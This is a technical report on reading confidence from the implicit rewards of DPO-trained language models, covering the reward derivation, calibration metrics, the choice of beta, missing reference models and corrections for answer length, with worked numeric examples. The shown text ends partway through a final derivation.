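# Deriving confidence from implicit rewards in preference-optimised language models

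## Preference training, implicit rewards and the meaning of confidence

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or other AI models mark the better one, and adjust the model towards the preferred answers. A popular method for this, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), also lets researchers compute a score for an answer, called its implicit reward, from the probabilities the trained model assigns to it. The difference between two answers' scores can be converted into a number between 0 and 1, which researchers often read as the model's confidence that the first answer is better than the second.

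When a language model compares "Canberra" and "Sydney" as answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", someone relying on it would like to know the model's confidence that "Canberra" is better. A confidence of 0.95 might justify acting on the answer, while 0.55 would be a reason to look it up. Several figures computed from a language model could be taken for this confidence, and they can differ widely for the same answer.

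### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

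An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36, and its log-probability is about −1.02. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. If every token of a 200-token answer has probability 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, however good it is. Programs therefore add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

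A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label is relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training models from human feedback, that the chosen answer is often only better than the rejected one, and that both may be correct or both wrong. The label also doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. Some early projects asked annotators to rate this on an eight-point scale, but kept only the choice for training.

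Often no human compares the answers. For mathematics, developers can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes a cruder method used for two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. The chosen answers came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller model from the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B, so the label indicates which model wrote the answer.

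To get from labels to scores, one needs an assumption about how hidden quality produces visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i>0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

With strengths of 3 and 1, the first item wins three comparisons in four. Writing each strength as $p_i=e^{r_i}$ gives scores that can take any value, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ leaves

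$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=r_i-r_j.$$

This function of the score difference $d$ is the sigmoid, written $\sigma(d)$. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 into 0.73, and a difference of 4 into 0.98. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The probabilities describe choices, so 0.73 means that a judge would pick the first item 73% of the time. If the judges share a misconception, a wrong answer can have a high probability even when the model of their behaviour is perfectly accurate.

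The older method based on this assumption uses an explicit reward model. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* explains that developers typically add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single score per answer, then train it to make σ(chosen score − rejected score) large across the preference pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the output of that sigmoid as the model's "confidence" that the chosen answer is the preferred one. DPO uses the same sigmoid, and its output is still called confidence, but the scores don't come from an explicit reward model.

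### Deriving the implicit reward

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second step trains the language model itself, called the policy and written $\pi$, to produce answers with high reward. For each prompt the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

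The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the policy generates. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

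Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the known solution to this problem and ran it backwards. First put both terms under one average and divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Next define a quantity that depends on the prompt and not on any single answer,

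$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and add and subtract its log. The expression to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the optimal policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

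Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ answers of just twenty tokens. But taking logs and solving for the reward isolates the awkward term:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels:

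$$P(y_A\succ y_B\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_B\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts it to make the labelled preferences as probable as possible, without a separate reward model. The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the reward margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of two answers. In this report, margin confidence is the sigmoid of the reward margin.

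The equation is exact for the optimal policy, which a trained policy only approximates. The training data show which response was preferred but, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes, not how strongly. So any graded probability has to come from the mixture of labels across many similar pairs.

### Only differences within one prompt have meaning

A toy example shows the cancelling. Suppose the model can give only three answers to the question about Australia, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and set β to 1. The reference model wrongly gives Sydney the highest probability.

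| Answer | True reward | Reference probability | Optimal policy's probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.10 | 0.277 | 1.018 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.60 | 0.611 | 0.018 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.30 | 0.112 | −0.982 |

Here $\log Z(x)$ is 0.982, and every implicit reward is lower than the true reward by that amount. The differences between rewards are unchanged, so Canberra's reward is still exactly 1 higher than Sydney's, which gives a margin confidence of 0.73.

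The absolute values, however, are no longer meaningful. Adding 5 to all three true rewards leaves the last two columns unchanged, because $Z(x)$ absorbs the increase. Rafailov and colleagues show the general result that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. DPO can recover one member of each such family but cannot distinguish between the members. So an answer with an implicit reward of 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 1 on another, and two excellent answers to one prompt can have the same implicit rewards as two dreadful answers to another. An implicit reward of zero means that training left the answer's probability unchanged, not that the answer is of middling quality.

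In the table, margin confidence favours Canberra, yet the optimal policy is more than twice as likely to write "Sydney". This is because the margin measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, which favoured "Sydney" even more strongly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a critique of DPO on this possibility. It shows that a policy can lower its training loss while still giving the rejected answer the higher probability, and argues that DPO's derivation tacitly assumes a reference model good enough to rule this out. That is a serious objection to DPO as a way of improving what a model writes, but it matters less for the margin as a measurement. The assumption fails in the toy case, and the margin still equals the reward difference exactly. However, a margin confidence above 0.5 does not imply that the model would give the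 better answer if asked.

### Four things called confidence

The most readily available measure of confidence is the output probability, the chance that the model generates a given answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that it is the only confidence signal a language model has by construction. But it also depends on wording, since "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" express the same belief and split the probability between them. It depends heavily on the text before the answer as well. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, holding each answer fixed and measuring its average probability per token (a geometric mean, to normalise for length). The mean was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed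 the prompt that had originally produced it.

Stated confidence is obtained by asking the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model a question and the model's own full response, then asks for a number from 0 to 100. This is the kind of confidence an ordinary user sees. The model generates the number as text, and it may not match the model's underlying probabilities. Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate, and found that the stated numbers barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

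P(True) falls between these two. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed models a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and measured the probability of "(A)". Because the reply is a single letter, this mostly avoids the problems of length and paraphrase. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Without worked examples in the prompt, its P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. With examples, it became fairly reliable, and answers scoring above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than answers in general.

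Unlike all of these, margin confidence needs a rival answer and, in DPO's version, a separate reference model. SimPO, a variant that *ξ-DPO* (2026) summarises, drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length. In the toy case, Canberra's output probability is 0.28, but its margin confidence depends on the rival and is 0.73 against Sydney and 0.88 against Melbourne. P(True) and a stated confidence are supposed to give the probability that an answer is correct, whereas margin confidence estimates the probability that a judge like those behind the training labels would prefer it to the rival.

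### Measuring whether a confidence is any good

The usual tests all need a confidence for each case and a record of whether the model was right. For preference pairs, the model picks the answer with the higher implicit reward, and the pick is right if it matches the label. Accuracy is the share of right picks. The confidence in a pick is the margin confidence of the picked answer over the other, so it never falls below 0.5. To keep the labels out of the confidence calculation, one can order each pair without looking at its label, for instance by hashing the two texts, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does.

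A confidence is calibrated if, among the cases given 0.8, about 80% turn out right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

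$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both, and always giving a confidence of 0.5 results in a Brier score of 0.25. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Consider five picks, of which the first three are right, under two scoring methods:

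| | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| Method 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Method 1 ranks the picks perfectly, giving the right pick the higher score in all six comparisons of a right pick with a wrong one. But its scores are far too high, averaging 0.95 where accuracy is 0.60. With bins of width 0.1, all five cases share a bin, so the ECE is the whole gap of 0.35. The Brier score is worse than that of a method that always answers 0.5. Method 2 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish right picks from wrong ones. ECE does not penalise this failure, which is a known weakness of the metric. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that anyone can push ECE towards zero by predicting the overall accuracy every time. ECE also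 depends on the choice of bins, and giving each of Method 1's cases its own bin raises its ECE to 0.39.

Researchers disagree about whether to judge confidence scores by how well they rank answers or by how well they are calibrated. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, on the ground that stated confidences and agreement rates have arbitrary scales that calibration measures would penalise. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, where people have to act on the score itself. Both positions seem right for different uses. Sorting cases so that a person can check the doubtful ones first requires only a good ranking, but a rule such as "act without review above 0.9" requires answers scored 0.9 to be correct about 90% of the time.

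A bad scale is easier to repair than a bad ranking. Replacing Method 1's scores with 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, in the same order, lowers the Brier score to 0.054 and leaves AUROC at 1. Rescaling cannot fix a bad ranking, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. When Kim and Kang changed the text before each answer, the AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the order of the answers must have changed. Multiplying every reward margin by the same positive constant after training changes only the scale. It makes margin confidence more or less extreme but keeps the pairs in the same order.

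## Computing a confidence from two answers' log-probabilities

Margin confidence needs four numbers: the log-probability of each of the two answers under the policy and under the reference model. Neither model has to generate text, because a program can feed the prompt and a finished answer through a model in one pass and read off the log-probability of each answer token. The sum of these is the answer's log-probability under that model.

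1. Under the policy, add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, leaving out the tokens of the prompt.
2. Do the same under the reference model, with exactly the same text.
3. For each answer, subtract the reference model's total from the policy's total.
4. Multiply both results by β. These are the two implicit rewards.
5. Subtract the second answer's implicit reward from the first's. This is the reward margin.
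6. Apply the sigmoid to the margin.

Suppose answer 1 has 40 tokens, answer 2 has 10, and the developers trained the policy with a β of 0.1.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −52 | −14 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −60 | −17 |
| Difference | 8 | 3 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The margin is 0.5, and the sigmoid turns it into a confidence of 0.62 that answer 1 is better. Swapping the answers gives a margin of −0.5 and a confidence of 0.38 that answer 2 is better, so the two confidences add up to 1.

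Published code often subtracts in a different order. The function in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first takes the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under each model, which here is −38 for the policy and −43 for the reference model. It then subtracts the reference model's difference from the policy's and multiplies the result, 5, by β. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published with DPO does the same.

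Papers also differ in how they name and scale this confidence. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it "preference perception confidence" and always put the labelled winner first, so a value below 0.5 means the model ranks the labelled loser higher. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also uses an equivalent measure, the hyperbolic tangent of half the margin, which runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0.24 in the example.

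### Which tokens to count

The prompt's tokens have the same log-probability whichever answer follows them, so they cancel in step 5, and including them by mistake leaves the margin correct. But the separate implicit rewards and any per-token averages will be wrong. The end-of-answer token does not cancel, because its probability depends on the text before it. The safe rule is to count it if the training code counted it.

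Unlike an explicit reward model's score, the implicit reward is a sum over the whole answer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a replication study on summarising Reddit posts, notes that the loss for an explicit reward model applies only to the end token, whereas DPO's loss applies to every token. It also found that the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers both generally fell during DPO training. Two negative rewards therefore don't indicate a mistake, because the confidence depends only on their difference.

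### Access to both models

The calculation requires the weights of both models, or an interface that returns the log-probability of every token in text the user supplies. This rules out most closed models. An interface that returns log-probabilities only for text the model has just written, or only for the few most likely tokens at each step, cannot be used to score an arbitrary answer. The formula also needs log-probabilities from the checkpoint before preference training, and a company selling access to the finished model has little reason to offer that checkpoint.

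Open weights are not always enough, because the developers must also have released the reference model. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different users' preferences, lists both models as a requirement. Only two of the 24 configurations it tested were DPO models. Further training after DPO is also a problem, because the released model is then no longer the policy that DPO fitted to the preference pairs.

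Computing requirements are a smaller obstacle. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, point out that the simplest program keeps two models in memory at once, but that a program can also run one model, store its log-probabilities, and then run the other.

### The role of beta

The confidence depends on β as well as the four log-probabilities. With a β of 0.5, the same example gives a margin of 2.5 and a confidence of 0.92.

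| β | Margin | Confidence in answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 |

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and tried values from 0.05 to 5 in an experiment on film reviews. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a study of error detection in language models, trained Qwen3-4B with a β of 0.05. Several papers call β a temperature, but it is unrelated to the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is.

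The right β is the one used in training, because it set the scale of the policy's log-ratios (the differences from step 3). If annotators choose the first kind of answer in 73% of a large group of similar pairs, DPO's loss on those pairs is lowest when the margin is 1, since the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73. A policy trained with a β of 0.1 reaches that margin when the two answers' log-ratios are 10 apart, and a policy trained with a β of 0.5 reaches it when they are 2 apart. Using a β of 0.5 with the first policy turns the gap of 10 into a margin of 5 and a confidence of 0.993, although annotators share that preference only 73% of the time. Using a β of 0.1 with the second policy turns the gap of 2 into a margin of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.55.

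This argument assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss. If training stopped short or overshot, even the value of β used in training will give confidences on the wrong scale, and refitting the scale on labelled pairs corrects this. Variants of DPO may also contain other constants that are easy to confuse with β, but step 4 uses only β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, uses β to convert log-ratios into units of reward and adds a separate coefficient for the strength of a preference.

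Rescaling the margins by β doesn't affect accuracy or AUROC, because it changes neither which answer is picked nor the order of the pairs. Zhou and Li leave β out and score each answer by its summed log-ratio, which is enough to measure accuracy. In the example, their method gives the two answers scores of 8 and 3. Passing the difference of 5 directly to the sigmoid implicitly sets β to 1 and gives a confidence of 0.993.

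This has two limits. Changing β before training produces a different policy, which may well rank answers differently. And measures that average confidences do depend on β, because the sigmoid flattens at both ends. For example, Zang and colleagues test how far a reward model's confidence falls when they disturb the same pairs, such as by translating an answer. With a very large β, most confidences are near 0 or 1, so a moderate change in the margins barely changes the average.

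### The log-odds identity

The margin and the output probabilities come from the same policy, and one line of algebra connects them. The margin $m$ of answer 1 over answer 2 is β times the difference between their log-ratios. Dividing by β and collecting the policy's terms on one side gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{m}{\beta}.$$

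The left side is the policy's log-odds between the two answers, which is positive when the policy is more likely to write answer 1 than answer 2. It equals the reference model's log-odds plus the margin divided by β. The equation only rearranges the definition of the margin, so it holds for any policy, even a badly trained one.

In the example, the equation is −38 = −43 + 5. The reference model is about 5 × 10¹⁸ times as likely to write answer 2 as answer 1, and the policy is about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as likely. Preference training has therefore shifted the odds towards answer 1 by a factor of about 148. As with Canberra and Sydney, the margin favours answer 1 even though the policy is more likely to write answer 2.

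Yang and colleagues state the same identity for the optimal policy, with the true difference in reward in place of the margin. They derive from it that the optimal policy favours the better answer only when the reference model's log-odds are greater than minus the reward difference divided by β. In the example, a β of 0.1 requires a margin above 4.3, or a confidence above 0.987, so a policy could have a confidence of 0.98 in answer 1 and still be more likely to write answer 2. With a β of 0.5, the margin must be above 21.5, where the confidence is within a billionth of 1.

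Much of the gap in the example arises because answer 1 is four times as long, and longer texts have lower probabilities. But the two measures can disagree even without a difference in length. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where β is 1 and the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one are −3 under the reference model and −1 under the policy. The margin is 2 and the confidence is 0.88, yet the policy is 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one.

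The same paper explains why DPO tends to leave pairs in this state. DPO scales its adjustment on each pair by one minus the margin confidence in the chosen answer. That factor is only 0.12 here, so training barely adjusts the policy on this pair, even though the policy still favours the rejected answer. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". It can arise only where the reference model favours the rejected answer, but such pairs are common. They measured three reference models based on Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs. Even the strongest, which had already gone through preference training, favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs.

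They also cite a finding that, after DPO training, the order of two answers by implicit reward matches their order by likelihood only about half the time, as it would if the two rankings were unrelated. Answer length alone probably does not explain this. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the variant without a reference model, cites similar evidence that DPO-trained models rank chosen and rejected answers no better than chance by average log-likelihood, which already divides by length.

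For training, Yuan and colleagues propose treating the reference model's log-odds as zero whenever it favours the rejected answer, so that training keeps pushing the policy until it favours the chosen one. They report better results on chat benchmarks. However, the modified formula does not work for computing confidence on an unlabelled pair, because it requires knowing which answer is the chosen one. The confidences it gives also do not add up to 1. In the first example, with a β of 0.1, answer 1 gets a confidence of 0.02 if it is the chosen answer, and answer 2 gets 0.38 if it is the chosen answer instead.

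### What happens without the right reference model

The margin measures the change from the reference model to the policy, so it depends equally on both. When the reference model is unavailable, a common workaround, used by Zang and colleagues, is to treat it as if it gave every answer a probability of 1. The reference terms then vanish, leaving a margin of β times the policy's log-odds. In the example, the margin falls from 0.5 to −3.8, so a confidence of 0.62 in answer 1 becomes a confidence of 0.98 in answer 2.

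In 2024, Lambert and colleagues measured the effect of removing the reference model on 14 DPO models with about 1.6 to 72 billion parameters (the caption of their comparison mentions ten). Their benchmark, RewardBench, measures how often a model gives the higher score to the verified better of two answers, so random scoring gets 50%. All 14 models were less accurate without the reference model. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct fell the most, from 82.2% to 64.2%, and Qwen1.5 7B Chat the least, from 71.3% to 66.8%. Tülu 2 13B fell from 78.8% to 62.9%, and Zephyr 7B Beta from 75.4% to 64.5%.

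The averages conceal large differences between the four sections of the benchmark:

| Section | Average change without the reference model (points) | Range across the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 | −16.2 to +35.8 |
| Chat Hard (trick questions and subtle differences) | −20.8 | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety (refusing dangerous requests but not harmless ones) | −28.3 | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | +3.2 | −1.6 to +13.7 |
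| Mean of the four | −11.6 | −18.0 to −4.5 |

The identity suggests why safety and reasoning differ. A policy's output probabilities combine the reference model's probabilities with the changes made by preference training. Preference training changes whether a model refuses a request, so removing the reference model's contribution makes the safety signal clearer. In the reasoning section, many pairs consist of a correct program and a copy with a bug, which may differ by only one or two tokens. A model trained on a lot of code probably assigns the correct version a higher probability even before preference training, and subtracting the reference model's log-odds would discard that information. This is an interpretation that the benchmark did not test, but scoring without a reference also did better in some later tests on correct and incorrect answers.

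On the Chat section, removing the reference model lowered the accuracy of eleven models by 1.7 to 16.2 points but raised that of the three Qwen1.5 models by 25 to 36 points. Those three had scored little better than chance with a reference model. Lambert and colleagues list the Qwen chat models among those whose developers said they had used DPO without clearly documenting the reference model. A wrong guess about the reference could explain the poor Chat scores, but it would not easily explain why the same models lost around 30 points on Chat Hard when the evaluators removed it. Mixtral's documentation had the same gap, yet Mixtral lost more than any other model, so the reference that the evaluators chose for it was evidently useful.

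Using the wrong reference model can be worse than using none. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately substituted a similar but different base model, accuracy dropped to about the level of random scoring, whereas the models without any reference still averaged 60% to 67%. In the worked example, if another reference model is slightly better at predicting the text of answer 1, it might give that answer a log-probability of −53 instead of −60. This difference of 0.175 per token makes each token about 19% more probable. The log-ratio for answer 1 then drops from 8 to 1, the margin becomes −0.2, and the confidence in answer 1 falls to 0.45. Two language models can easily differ by this much for reasons unrelated to preferences, such as their training text.

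The right reference checkpoint is often not the raw base model. Rafailov and colleagues used a model already fine-tuned on example answers where they had one, and otherwise made their own by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. *Know When You're Wrong* used a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model. Yuan and colleagues describe some methods that update the reference model during training. There is then no single fixed reference, and subtracting the original checkpoint's log-probabilities gives a different quantity from the one used in the loss.

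## Correcting for the length of the answers

In the worked example, answer 1 has the higher implicit reward, but it is also four times as long as answer 2. Its log-ratio of 8 comes from 40 tokens, an average of 0.2 per token. Answer 2's log-ratio of 3 comes from 10 tokens, an average of 0.3. Averaging the log-ratio over tokens therefore favours answer 2.

### How length enters the implicit reward

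An answer's log-ratio is a sum with one term for each token:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}a_t,\qquad a_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. As *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, DPO multiplies every one of these terms by the same β, however much or little the token has to do with the preference.

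Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of the ordinary effect of length. A 400-token answer has a far lower log-probability than a 100-token answer under both models, and the part they share cancels. The change made by preference training remains, and it can also build up token by token. Suppose training has made the policy slightly better at predicting the general style of the chosen answers, which raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05. The 400-token answer then gains 20 and the 100-token answer gains 5. With a β of 0.1, the margin is 1.5 and the confidence in the longer answer is 0.82, even if the two are equally good.

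If training instead lowers the log-probability of the average token, a longer answer loses more implicit reward. The sum therefore does not inherently favour long answers, but it multiplies the average shift per token by the number of tokens. In practice, implicit rewards often rise with length, which *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes as a known problem of DPO.

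### Length bias in a model's own answers

The best-known measurement comes from Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences, one of dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The answers annotators chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the DPO-trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

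Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data. On answers that the trained policy had written itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the reward (a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68). A test on held-out pairs from the training dataset can therefore show little or no length bias even when the same model's confidence in its own, longer answers depends heavily on length.

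The regression is limited as evidence about margin confidence because it pools answers to different prompts, whose implicit rewards are not comparable, whereas a margin compares two answers to the same prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared answers to the same prompt in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. As part of a method for labelling new training data, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a DPO-trained model and paired the answer with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest. The higher-reward answer was 1,031 characters longer on average. Two randomly chosen answers would show a smaller gap than these extremes, but higher implicit reward clearly goes with greater length. The preference labels are unlikely to explain this, because the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the model's original DPO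 training, had nearly the same average length.

### Three corrections

The simplest correction replaces the sum with the average log-ratio per token:

$$r_{\mathrm{LN}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training with this reward is called length-normalised DPO. It needs a much larger β, because an average is much smaller than a sum. For two answers of $n$ tokens each, the normalised margin equals the ordinary one if the new β is $n$ times the old one. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small mathematics model, uses a β of 5, which matches an ordinary β of 0.1 for answers of 50 tokens and 0.01 for answers of 500. In the worked example, a β of 5 gives rewards of 1.0 and 1.5, a margin of −0.5 and a confidence in answer 1 of 0.38, so the preference switches from answer 1 to answer 2.

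When both answers have the same length, averaging cannot change which one scores higher, but it can change how pairs rank by margin because it shrinks the margins of long pairs more than those of short ones. In general, averaging can change both accuracy and AUROC, whereas multiplying all margins by the same constant does not.

SimPO also averages, but leaves out the reference model:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

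The division is essential when there is no reference model to cancel the ordinary effect of length. In the example, the average log-probabilities are −1.3 and −1.4. With a β of 2, the margin is 0.2 and the confidence in answer 1 is 0.55.

The average log-probability also depends on length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that log-probabilities rose steadily towards the end of a response, so longer responses had higher averages. *SimPO* reports rank correlations between average log-probability and length on held-out answers of 0.34 for a SimPO model, 0.59 for a DPO model, and 0.82 for a model trained with SimPO's formula but without the division by length. The average log-ratio should depend less on length, because the reference model's probabilities probably also rise towards the end.

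The third correction keeps the sum and subtracts a penalty for length. Chen and colleagues use

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters instead of tokens. They searched for the α that brought the average length difference between winners and losers closest to zero. A value of 0.023 cut it from 1,031 characters to −21. The unit matters a great deal. At four characters per token, the penalty in the worked example lowers the margin from 0.5 to −2.26, for a confidence of 0.09 in answer 1. Someone who applied the same α to tokens would get a margin of −0.19 and a confidence of 0.45.

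| Formula | Reward of answer 1 | Reward of answer 2 | Confidence in answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| SimPO, β = 2 | −2.6 | −2.8 | 0.55 |
| DPO with a penalty of 0.023 per character | −2.88 | −0.62 | 0.09 |

### Matching the formula to the training

The choice among these four estimates should depend on which formula was used in training, as with β, and not on which estimate looks most plausible. DPO fits the sigmoid of the summed margin, and SimPO fits the sigmoid of a margin between averages. If DPO produced the policy in the example, its training supports 0.62, while 0.38 comes from a formula that was never fitted to data. Another formula may still rank a finished model's answers better, but that needs testing on labelled pairs, and the scale needs refitting.

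Averaging also breaks the link with the original reward. Dividing DPO's equation for the reward by the length of the answer gives

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{|y|}=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log Z(x).$$

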